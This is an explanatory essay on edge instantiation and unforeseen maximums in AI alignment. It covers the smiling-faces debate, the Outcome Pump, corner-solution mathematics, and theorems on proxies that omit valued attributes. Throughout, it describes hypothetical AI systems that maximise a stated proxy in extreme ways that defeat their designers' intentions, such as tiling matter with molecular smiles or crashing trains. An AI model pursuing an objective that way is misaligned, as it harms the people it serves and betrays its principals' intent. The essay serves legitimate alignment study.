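# Edge instantiation and unforeseen maximums: how optimising a simply stated objective produces extreme, catastrophic outcomes

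## The problem and where the idea came from

Edge instantiation and unforeseen maximums are concepts from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting artificial agents to do what their designers want. Both describe failures that happen because an agent is good at pursuing its goal. A designer gives a powerful agent a simply stated goal and expects the agent to reach it in an ordinary, acceptable way. The agent searches more widely than the designer did and finds an option that the designer would have hated but that meets the stated goal better. That option is an *unforeseen maximum*. *Edge instantiation* is the tendency of such options to be extreme, involving things so numerous, so small or so unusual that they no longer serve the goal's original purpose. Theorists worry about this mainly for systems much more capable than people, because such a system could both devise and carry out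 an extreme plan.

### A galaxy of smiling faces

The standard example began as a serious proposal in Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) for how people could live safely alongside machines far cleverer than themselves. Hibbard had no faith in rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because laws are always ambiguous, and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give the machines something like love instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness and act on the predictions.

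Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had circulated a draft of the chapter two years earlier. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) quotes the passage he objected to. If an AI with such values were superintelligent, Yudkowsky asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" The trained recogniser might count a face a few molecules wide as a smile, and a machine able to rearrange matter could make far more of those than there will ever be smiling people. Hibbard rejected the forecast, arguing that a machine clever enough to control a galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

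Yudkowsky's August 2008 blog post *Magical Categories* describes a recogniser that learns from labelled examples, with smiles in one class and frowns, cats, boats and cars in the other. The examples include no molecular smiley faces, because nobody can make one yet. At least two concepts therefore fit the training data equally well, one that includes molecular faces and one that excludes them, and the data don't determine which the machine will learn. While the machine is weak, it can obtain smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work whichever concept it has learned. If it has learned the concept that includes molecular faces, the problem appears only once it can manufacture them. Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that correction would then come too late, because a few frantic human frowns would count for little against an enormous number of molecular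 faces.

Hibbard did warn in his article against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because that might reward the machine for the deaths of unhappy people. If Yudkowsky is right, Hibbard still overlooked a worse maximum.

### The terms

Hibbard's machine is an *optimiser*: a process that searches a set of options for those that score high on some scale. An optimiser can be a program, a training procedure, an agent or a mindless process such as natural selection. Its distinguishing feature is that its results are easier to predict than its steps. *Optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose victory an observer can predict far more confidently than his next move. The page also measures how much optimisation a result represents. If an undirected process would do at least as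 well with probability *p*, the result represents log₂(1/*p*) bits of optimisation, so a one-in-a-million solution represents about 19.9 bits.

The scale is the *objective*, the rule that gives each option or outcome a score. Economists and decision theorists call it a utility function, and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, it is usually called a reward function. The *option space* is everything the optimiser can consider doing, and for a superintelligence it includes many things no human would list. *True utility* is how good an outcome is by the designers' real values. The designers cannot write those values down in full, so they use a *proxy*, an objective they can state or measure. Sven Neth's 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* lists everyday proxies: test scores for education, step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare, and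 citations for good research. Smiles are a decent proxy for happiness under ordinary conditions.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school that teaches to the test can raise its scores without educating its students better.

Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* defines the failure in three parts. Here *U* is the objective and *V* is true utility.

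1. The designer runs through the options that come to mind and finds that option *a* has the highest *U*. The designer concludes that a machine maximising *U* will probably do *a*.
2. The designer also believes that *a* is good, meaning that *V*(*a*) is high. Building the machine therefore looks like a fine idea.
3. The machine's option space contains *a*, but it also contains an attainable option *b* that the designer never considered. *U*(*b*) is greater than *U*(*a*), while *V*(*b*) is far lower than *V*(*a*), or *b* is outright harmful.

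For Hibbard, *a* is making people happy and *b* is the molecular faces. The designer may be right about everything in the first two steps except the forecast. Making people happy is good, and it does produce more smiles than anything else on the designer's list. The mistake is to assume that the best option the designer thought of is the best option there is. On his page, Yudkowsky applies the same schema to a 2009 proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber to reward a machine for its progress in compressing sensory data.

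The schema doesn't require *b* to be outlandish. *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, a 2021 conference paper by Christof Wolf-Brenner, gives the example of an AI with the goal of improving schoolchildren's grades, which might simply hand them the answers to the next test. A designer could easily miss that option, and it would defeat the purpose of the grades, yet it is a small and familiar kind of cheating. Edge instantiation is the narrower claim that, for most objectives anyone can write down or teach, the highest score sits at an edge of the option space, where some quantity has gone as far as it can go. The option found there will look, in Yudkowsky's words, "strange, weird, and extreme". A longer brainstorm might catch the overlooked options if they were mostly ordinary, but if they cluster at the extremes, they are where people are least likely to look.

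Both ideas fall under a broader one, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called *perverse instantiation* in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a perverse instantiation, an AI satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. The term is broader because the outcome need not be the highest-scoring option available, or one that nobody had thought of. John Danaher, who summarised the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, retells Bostrom's version of the smile example. Programmers who ask an AI to make people smile may imagine it telling jokes, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile would be more efficient.

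Wolf-Brenner objects to that breadth because people use AI precisely to find solutions they have not thought of, and so could not have intended. His example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000, and its creators were as surprised as the spectators. If "perverse" means only that the programmers did not intend the method, then Move 37 was perverse, which is absurd. This is a good objection to a loose reading of Bostrom, but not to the three-part schema, which also requires low true utility. Move 37 was unforeseen and scored well, but it also helped to win the game, which was what AlphaGo's designers wanted. The definition now depends on true utility, which nobody can state in full, so there will still be hard cases where people disagree about whether an outcome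 was bad.

### From genies to reference pages

The basic idea is very old. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Genies in folk tales grant wishes literally and ruin the wisher. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, traces the idea's application to artificial minds back at least to 1947 and Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots built to protect people from harm end up forbidding them almost everything.

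In November 2007, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* replaced the genie with an imaginary device that has no mind, the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that keeps resetting events unless a specified outcome occurs, which makes that outcome likely. The user can also score outcomes, so that a better score makes a reset less probable. Suppose that the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device does not accept English, so the user points it at her photograph and enters her distance from the centre of the building, with greater distance making a reset less likely. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the building at great speed.

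That result scores very well on the measure the user entered. The user had asked only for distance, but cared about the mother's life, her health, her state of mind and much else. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In May 2024 he added a note to the post to correct a misreading. He wrote that the post is about how much information a system would need to have among its *values*, and that he had never argued that a superintelligence would be unable to predict or understand what people value.

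*Magical Categories* followed in 2008, and in January 2009 Yudkowsky published "Value is Fragile", which argues that only a narrow range of the outcomes a superintelligence could bring about is good by human values, and that value falls quickly outside that range in every direction. Danaher quotes a later comparison in which Yudkowsky points out that dialling nine of a telephone number's ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar. The argument for catastrophic outcomes needs this thesis as a separate premise, because without it a machine that missed the intended option might still choose something nearly as good.

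Bostrom's book brought the argument to a wide readership in 2014. In November of that year Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, restated it in general terms in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org (Russell, 2014). He considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. In the burning building example, the objective depends on distance but not on whether the mother survives. Russell linked the point to the stories of Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". His "often" leaves open which systems and which objectives behave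 this way. Neth quotes the remark as the intuition behind later mathematical work that tries to settle that question.

The terms "unforeseen maximum" and "edge instantiation" come from Arbital, an online reference site where Yudkowsky and others wrote pages on alignment in the mid-2010s. Those pages also gave the argument its general form. Yudkowsky explained there that the worry came from seeing people in the field propose goals for an AI and miss, on paper, maximums that a critic could point out in a sentence. He took this as a reason to expect that designers would also miss the maximums that appear only after a machine becomes more capable.

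### Ambiguity and malice

Readers often mistake the argument for a complaint about vague instructions. Wolf-Brenner comes close to this when he discusses the smile example. He asks what counts as a smile, whether the AI should maximise the number of smiles, their duration or their intensity, and who "us" refers to, and he blames the programmers for leaving these questions open. He compares the AI to someone who makes a ham sandwich for a guest without knowing the guest is vegetarian.

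Vague objectives cause failures too, but edge instantiation can occur even when the objective is precise. Distance from the centre of a building, for example, is an exact quantity. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard a recogniser that accepts every human facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and rejects everything else. The machine still takes a human face, wires it into a permanent smile and starts making copies. The pattern of errors also differs. A machine that picked at random among the possible readings of an unclear order would sometimes choose the ordinary one, but an optimiser picks the option with the highest score, so its departures from the ordinary case are systematic if edge instantiation is real.

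The Outcome Pump is incapable of spite, but the genie stories encourage another misreading, that the machine is spiteful. A commenter in Grace's reading group pointed out that fictional genies look for ways to trick the person making the wish, whereas the agents in Bostrom's examples pursue only their goal and violate unstated wishes as a side effect.

This matters for a well-known objection by the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Grace reproduces. Pinker argues that stories of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and asks why clever robots would want to depose their masters or massacre bystanders, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". That is a fair reply to a forecast that robots will be ambitious. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom also start from the premise that intelligence doesn't supply goals. They argue that it therefore won't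 supply kind ones, and that a very capable machine will pursue whatever objective its designers managed to write down.

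## Why the highest score lies at an extreme

Edge instantiation is a claim about where the highest score lies. For one large family of problems, that score provably lies at an extreme. The proof depends only on the shape of the objective and of the limits on what is possible, not on AI or anyone's intentions.

### Corners and curves

An objective is linear if each extra unit of a quantity adds the same amount to the score, however much of it there already is. A limit is linear if it caps a weighted sum of the quantities. With two quantities, such limits can enclose a polygon. The points inside the polygon and on its boundary are the available options, and together they form the feasible region. With more quantities, the region becomes a many-dimensional solid with flat sides.

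Any option in the region that is not a corner lies partway along a straight line segment that stays inside the region. This segment can be extended in both directions until it meets the region's limits. A linear score changes at a constant rate along the segment, so at least one end scores at least as well as the original option. Moving to the better end brings the option up against a further limit. Repeating this process leads to a corner after a finite number of moves, without lowering the score. So no option in the region can beat the best corner, although a whole edge may tie with it.

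The argument also works for objectives with increasing returns, which are convex. A straight line between two points on a convex objective's graph never passes below the graph, so the score partway along a segment can't exceed the better of the two ends. The argument relies only on this property. The region can have curved sides, as long as it is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own boundary. A continuous convex objective then reaches its maximum at an extreme point, which is a point that doesn't lie between two other points of the region. The extreme points of a polygon are its corners, and those of a disc are all the points on its rim.

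Suppose someone has 10 units of a resource to divide between *x* and *y*, so that *x* + *y* is at most 10 and neither is negative. The possible allocations form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The objective 2*x* + *y* equals 0, 20 and 10 at those corners, so the best option is (10, 0). Even if the objective is 1.01*x* + *y*, which makes a unit of *y* worth 99 per cent as much as a unit of *x*, the best option is still to have no *y*.

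If the objective is instead 2√*x* + √*y*, which has diminishing returns, the maximum is no longer at the corner. Increasing *x* raises the score at the rate 1/√*x*, and increasing *y* raises it at the rate 1/(2√*y*). At the best split the two rates are equal, because otherwise moving some of the resource from one to the other would raise the score. That gives *x* = 4*y*, so the best option is (8, 2), which scores about 7.07, against 6.32 for (10, 0). It still lies on the edge where the whole resource goes into *x* and *y*.

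Now suppose the resource has a third use, *z*, which the designer values but left out of the objective, with *x* + *y* + *z* at most 10. Every unit of *z* takes a unit away from *x* or *y*, so the maximum is (8, 2, 0). The diminishing returns that kept some *y* in the solution have no effect on *z*, because *z* is not in the objective. Later theorems on omitted attributes generalise this pattern.

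### The cheapest adequate diet

Economists have a well-known example of a corner solution. In *The Cost of Subsistence*, Stigler (1945) looked for the cheapest diet that met nutritionists' minimums for nine nutrients (calories, protein, and various minerals and vitamins), using prices for 77 foods. He knew of no method for solving the problem exactly, so he worked out a diet by clever trial and error. It cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

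The exact answer came two years later from the simplex method, which searches for the best option by moving from corner to corner. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990), a memoir by the method's inventor, reports that nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 days of combined work to find the optimum of $39.69, which was 24 cents less than Stigler's figure.

The two diets are nearly as similar in content as in price. *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited* (Garille and Gass, 2001) reviews Stigler's version, and Google's programming tutorial *The Stigler Diet Problem* solves the same problem by computer. The tutorial reports the dollars spent on each food, which readers can convert to weights using its price list.

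| Food | Stigler's diet, per year | Computed optimum, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | 299 lb |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | 378 lb |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | 111 lb |
| Spinach | 23 lb | 23 lb |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | none |
| Beef liver | none | 2.6 lb |

The optimum includes more than a pound of dried beans every day. Stigler wrote of such diets, "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." According to Dantzig, he also remarked in a footnote that officially recommended low-cost diets cost twice as much. Presumably much of the difference paid for variety and taste, which his objective left out.

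The geometry explains why the list is so short. Just as two lines fix a point in a plane, 77 limits that all hold exactly are needed to fix a corner when there are 77 unknown quantities. The problem has nine nutrient minimums and 77 limits that stop the amount of each food from falling below zero. At most nine of the limits that hold exactly can be nutrient minimums, so at least 68 foods must be at zero, which leaves no more than nine in the diet.

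A shopper could reach the same conclusion by swapping foods. With ten foods and nine nutrients, there is always a way to buy more of some foods and less of others without changing any of the nutrient totals. Either that swap or its reverse doesn't raise the bill, so the shopper can continue until one of the ten foods is no longer in the diet. Choosing from 7,700 foods might make the cheapest diet cheaper, but by the same reasoning the shopper would still never need more than nine of them.

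In Google's solution, only five nutrients are exactly at their minimums: calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C. The other four exceed their minimums as a side effect, with iron at five times the requirement. The five exact minimums and the 72 foods left out of the diet make up the 77 limits, and the diet contains the remaining five foods.

### The arithmetic of the smiling faces

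Similar geometry applies to Hibbard's smile-maximising machine. If all its faces have the same shape and density, the matter in each is proportional to the cube of its diameter *d*. The number of faces it can make from a fixed amount of matter is therefore proportional to 1/*d*³, so halving the diameter allows eight times as many. A human face is about 20 centimetres across, and a face a few molecules wide might measure two nanometres, a hundred million times smaller. The matter in one human-sized face would make about 10²⁴ of the tiny ones.

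The objective counts smiling faces regardless of size. Size affects the score only because larger faces use more matter, so the number that can be made is proportional to 1/*d*³, where *d* is the diameter of a face. That number keeps rising as the faces shrink, until they reach the smallest size that is physically possible and that the machine's recogniser still accepts. The highest-scoring face therefore barely qualifies as a smile, just as the cheapest diet contains barely enough calcium.

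Diminishing returns alone do not lower the best number of faces. If the score is the square root of the number of faces, more faces still score higher, so the best number is still the largest possible. Diminishing returns change the best number only when the objective includes something else that uses the same matter.

A designer might instead reward size directly by giving each face a score of *d*ᵃ for some exponent *a*. The total is then proportional to *d*ᵃ⁻³. If *a* is below 3, the smallest faces still give the highest total, including when *a* = 2, which rewards the visible area of the smile. If *a* is above 3, one gigantic face containing all the matter scores highest. If *a* is exactly 3, every size gives the same total. No exponent makes the human size uniquely best. To get human-sized faces, the designer would have to write an objective that peaks at that size, which requires noticing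 in advance that size would matter.

### Extreme portfolios

Investors have struggled for decades with objectives that lead to extreme portfolios. An investor who knows what every asset will return, and wants only the largest total, has a linear objective. The solution, which *Portfolio Optimization with Estimation Errors* (2024) calls trivial, is to put everything into the asset with the largest return.

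Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method, which dates from the 1950s, moves the best portfolio away from that corner by trading expected return against risk, measured as the portfolio's variance. Mixing assets that don't move in step lowers the variance, so the best portfolio is usually a spread. As in the square-root example, the objective curves in a way that lets a mix score higher than the extremes.

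In practice the money often ends up concentrated in a few assets. Nobody knows the true expected returns, variances and correlations, so investors estimate them. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, found that the method's main fault is that it tends to maximise the effects of errors in those estimates. He warned that without constraints it can do worse than dividing the money equally.

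Small errors in the estimated returns can change the portfolio weights greatly, an effect that *Efficient Asset Management* (Michaud, 1998) describes as "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out". Suppose two funds have a correlation of 0.95 and each has a volatility (the standard deviation of its annual return) of 20 per cent, and a portfolio's score is its expected return minus its variance. If the two funds have the same expected return, the best portfolio is half and half. If the estimates put one fund a single percentage point ahead, the best portfolio has 175 per cent of the investor's money in that fund, with the extra 75 per cent raised by selling the other fund short, that is, by selling borrowed shares in it. Yet ten years of data leave a standard error of about two percentage points on the difference between the funds' returns, so a one-point gap could easily be noise.

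But the formula gives exactly the same portfolio if the one-point gap is real, so estimation error can't be the only cause of extreme weights. *Extreme mean-variance solutions* (2009) argues that the way investors set up the problem, with only a budget constraint, plays a more fundamental role than estimation error. The two-fund example supports that view. This setup makes the holdings extreme, and the errors help to decide which assets get the extreme weights.

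How much harm extreme weights do is disputed. Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that talk of "error maximisation" was hype. He has a point when assets are near-substitutes. If the two funds above have equal expected returns, the lopsided portfolio earns as much on average as the even split, but its volatility is 21.3 per cent rather than 19.7, which is worse but not ruinous. Michaud's *Comment on* Kritzman (2019) revisited the two cases in Kritzman's paper and simulated what happens when an investor has only estimates to work from. With eight national stock indices and moderate risk aversion, the optimised portfolio scored 1.3 on average, while equal weighting scored 3.0. With four very different assets, the two approaches scored about the same. Michaud has an improved optimiser of his own to promote, but the simulation does show a real loss in the first case.

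The usual remedies bring the maximum back towards ordinary portfolios. One remedy is to add constraints. Michaud treats two as standard: the weights must add up to 100 per cent, and the investor may not sell short. In the two-fund example, banning short selling changes the split from 175 and −75 per cent to 100 and 0, which is less extreme but still a corner. Another remedy is shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler or more typical value. Lowering the estimated correlation from 0.95 to 0.5 changes the best split to 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao (2021) found that shrinking the covariances, which describe how assets move together, improves performance. Both remedies rely on the investor already having a fair idea of what a sensible portfolio looks like.

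### When the maximum is ordinary

Some objectives peak at a moderate value. A thermostat that loses points for every degree above or below 20 scores highest at 20. A designer who knows the right amount of something can build that amount into the objective. Diminishing returns can also produce a balanced result, provided they apply to everything valuable that competes for the same resources.

Tighter limits can make even a corner solution unremarkable. In *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, Wallingford and Masters (2025) describe a classroom version of Stigler's problem with 60 foods from a Boston supermarket. They explain that early versions often had only a few lower bounds and so produced diets with extreme quantities of a few foods. Their version has 21 lower bounds and 16 upper bounds on nutrients, and it requires the diet to supply exactly the energy a person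 uses. The cheapest diet for a woman contains 11 foods and costs $2.88 a day, and students can imagine eating it. This diet is still a corner, with 11 limits holding exactly, and it can change abruptly. When the price of fat-free milk doubles, whole milk replaces it entirely, although the total cost rises by only one cent.

A mathematical extreme point is therefore not always a strange or harmful option. Edge instantiation follows only if the acceptable options also lie well away from the extreme points, as they do when the only requirements on a diet are nine nutrient minimums. The theorems cover linear and convex objectives on convex regions, and many real-world choices don't meet those conditions. They therefore don't establish that *most* objectives people might give to a powerful machine have their maximums at an extreme.

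Still, the troublesome shape is probably common, because the easiest objectives to state are counts and totals, such as the number of smiles, the amount of money or the distance from a burning building. These are linear in whatever they measure. An objective with a safer shape takes much more work, because its designer has to identify every valued quantity that competes for the same resources and decide how much of each is enough.

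## What happens to whatever the objective omits or weighs wrongly

In the example of dividing 10 units of a resource, *z* ended up with nothing because the objective left it out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that the same thing happens across a wide range of objectives and resource limits. They also looked for conditions under which the omission does serious harm. Later authors have questioned those conditions and shown that an objective can fail badly even when it leaves nothing out.

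### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world with *L* numbers, one for each attribute that the designer cares about. True utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute has a lower bound. Resources are limited, so they include a function for resource use that rises with every attribute and can't exceed a fixed limit. Once resource use reaches that limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

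The proxy depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and rises with each of those *J*. The rest are *unmentioned attributes*. A machine then changes the world gradually, pushing the proxy towards the highest value it can reach. It can take any route that stays within the budget.

Theorem 1 states that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute in that state is at its lower bound. Suppose one unmentioned attribute were still above its bound. The machine could lower it slightly, which would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the budget. It could then use the freed budget to increase an attribute that counts towards the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the supposed final state can't have been the best one.

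Russell said that optimisers "often" produce such extremes, and Theorem 1 gives conditions under which they always do. The conditions are that every unmentioned attribute uses resources the machine could put towards the proxy, and that the machine has enough control over the world to redirect them. If an attribute uses no such resources, the machine has no reason to reduce it.

Neth points out that the proof doesn't require people to value the attributes in the proxy, so it also covers objectives such as Hibbard's smiles, which matter mainly as a sign of happiness. As long as happiness uses resources that could produce more smiles, the machine will drive happiness down to its lower bound. This happens even if the two reliably went together before anyone started optimising.

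This does not yet prove that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that a state with every unmentioned attribute at its minimum might be the best one available. Whether it is depends on how low the minimum is and what people gain in exchange.

### A recommendation system

Their worked example is a system that ranks videos, articles or posts. The designers care about four things: advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of users' engagement (*B*), the diversity of the content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). True utility is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality takes more effort, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers settle for *A* + *B* as their proxy.

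Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a site that starts with a chronological or random feed, so diversity and well-being are high at first. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and no attribute can fall below zero. These numbers are illustrative. If the system raises *A* and *B* together, lowers *C* and *D* together and always uses the whole budget, it passes through the following states.

| State (*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*) | Proxy | True utility |
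|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well. Because costs grow with the square of each attribute, raising *A* from 1 to 2 uses only 3 units of the budget, while lowering *C* from 7 to 6 frees 13. The system can give up a little diversity for a lot of revenue, and the designers would approve. True utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes are equal. After that, further trades lose more true utility than they gain, but the decline doesn't show in the proxy, which keeps rising.

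The end of the process does the most damage for the least gain. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the proxy has reached 99 per cent of its maximum and true utility is back where it started. Diversity and well-being now take up 2 of the 100 units in the budget. When the system takes those too, the proxy gains its last one per cent, about 0.14, and true utility falls by about 1.9, which is all the net harm in this example.

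Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy used. But with the illustrative numbers, a proxy with three of the four attributes would end at about 17.3, above the starting level, even though the fourth attribute would still be at zero. A proxy with one attribute would end at 10. The theorem about what happens to unmentioned attributes therefore applies to all of these proxies, but only some of them leave people worse off.

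### How bad it can get

The lower bound of zero limits the harm in that example, because the site can't do worse than lose all its diversity and well-being. A simpler example in Neth's paper shows what happens when the bound moves. True utility is *x* + *y*, where the attributes *x* and *y* might be happiness and beauty. The proxy is *x* alone, and resources cap 2ˣ + 2ʸ at 20.

The best state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, giving a true utility of 6.64. If *y* can't fall below zero, maximising the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25. If *y* can fall as far as −10, the machine pushes it to −10 while *x* rises only to 4.32, and true utility drops to about −5.7. Because *x* can't exceed 4.33 however far *y* falls, lowering the bound on *y* makes the outcome worse without limit.

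Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which this happens. For every level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the budget, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact. A compact set is bounded, so moving far enough from any state in it either exceeds the budget or brings utility below that level.

If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any attribute it omits and any level of utility, however low, there is a threshold for the attribute's lower bound. If the bound is below that threshold, optimisation will eventually reduce true utility to the chosen level or further.

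The proof builds on the argument for Theorem 1. The states whose true utility is at least the chosen level form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the machine can lower the omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, provided the attribute is above its lower bound. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its true utility must be below the chosen level. A machine that keeps raising the proxy will eventually exceed the highest score in the set, and from then on true utility stays below the chosen level.

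The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. As the machine puts more resources into the proxy's attributes, each further unit either adds less to true utility or takes more resources to produce, and eventually the gain is no longer worth what is given up for it. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the reason that losses keep growing when an objective omits something valuable.

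Neth gives a contrasting case in which compactness fails. The budget limits *x* + *y* to at most 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Moving a unit from *x* to *y* always raises true utility by one, so the designer should want the machine to continue as far as it can. Lowering the minimum allowed value of *x* from 0 to −10 raises the true utility of the final state from 10 to 20.

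### Neth's objections

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell took their theorem to show that, under these conditions, optimisation is bound to go too far eventually. Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for that conclusion because it is both too weak and too strong.

It is too weak because the guarantee only applies if the lower bounds are low enough, and they might not be. In the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ, suppose that neither attribute can fall below zero. Maximising *x* then leads to a final state worth 4.25. That is harmful if the world started at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but a slight improvement if it started at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. If the lower bound for *y* were −1, the final utility would be about 3.3, which is a loss from (2, 2) as well.

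The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a limit to how bad things can get. With such a function, every feasible state is at or above that limit, so the set of feasible states at least that good is the whole feasible set. That set stretches down forever if one ignores the lower bounds, so it isn't compact. To show why this matters, Neth squeezes *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which keeps the ranking of states the same. The state (3, 3) now scores 0.998 and the state that maximises the proxy scores 0.986, so maximising *x* still makes things worse, but compactness no longer holds.

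These objections show that compactness is not a general explanation of why proxies fail, but they weaken the theorem itself less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when losses can be arbitrarily large, which is possible only if utility has no lower bound. Determining whether a particular system will leave people worse off requires a different condition.

Neth offers two conditions. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every state that is best by true utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, optimising the proxy ends in a state where every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound, so that state can't be one of the best. Minimal Balance is a weak assumption, but it only lets us conclude that the final state isn't optimal. That state can still be better than the starting one, as in the example that starts at (2, 2), where Minimal Balance also holds.

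*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is currently above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than the current state. Theorem 1 then implies that maximising the proxy must end in a state worse than the starting one. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition, because no feasible state with *y* at zero is worth more than 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not. Neth's everyday example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. It might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

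Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommendation example, a state with either diversity or well-being at zero and the other three attributes at 5.8 is worth 17.3. The start is worth only 16, so Actual Balance fails. Optimising the proxy *A* + *B* still does harm, because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero. A weaker condition would cover this case too: every feasible state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their bounds must be worse than the start.

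Given Theorem 1, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem shows that the omitted attributes will go to their minimum, and Actual Balance is the further assumption that this would be worse than what people have now. Its advantage is that designers can try to judge whether it is true, by looking for something outside the objective that exists today and whose complete loss nothing inside the objective could make up for. Few people would think that Stigler's savings made up for the taste and variety missing from his diet, and the judgement would be easy for an objective that omitted human survival.

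Neth measures the loss against two baselines. Compared with the best feasible state, optimising the proxy in the example loses about 2.4 in true utility wherever the world starts. Compared with the starting state, it loses 1.75 from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2). The first baseline is relevant when the alternative is to learn what true utility is and maximise that, which would be worthwhile if it used up less than about 2.4 in utility, and the second is relevant when the alternative is to leave things alone.

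All these results concern where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm starts. True utility might fall from the first step, or it might rise for a long time before it falls, which would give people a chance to change the proxy or stop the machine.

### Nearly right almost everywhere

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate an objective that omits nothing would have to be to avoid these problems. In the paper's scenario, researchers use a training method that guarantees that an agent's values resemble human values to some specified degree. They then deploy the agent, and its power to optimise grows without limit. The paper calls the agent's values *catastrophic* if this growth drives expected human value down to the lowest level available, whatever the starting point or method of optimisation. The definition is relative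 to the options available, so a catastrophe in this sense could be as serious as a train crash or as minor as a bad dinner.

Their simplest result concerns a world with a finite number of states, *N*. People and the agent both score every state from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. The training method guarantees that the two disagree on no more than a fraction β of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, the agent's values can meet this guarantee and still be catastrophic whenever β is at least 1/*N*, which allows at least one error. That error could give the worst state a score of 1, and the agent would then prefer it to every other state. The guarantee therefore ensures safety only if it allows no errors.

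Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, where two trains are approaching.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings, but it will still choose the crash. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576, so an agent could make the fatal error and still pass a test that allows disagreement on only one setting in a million.

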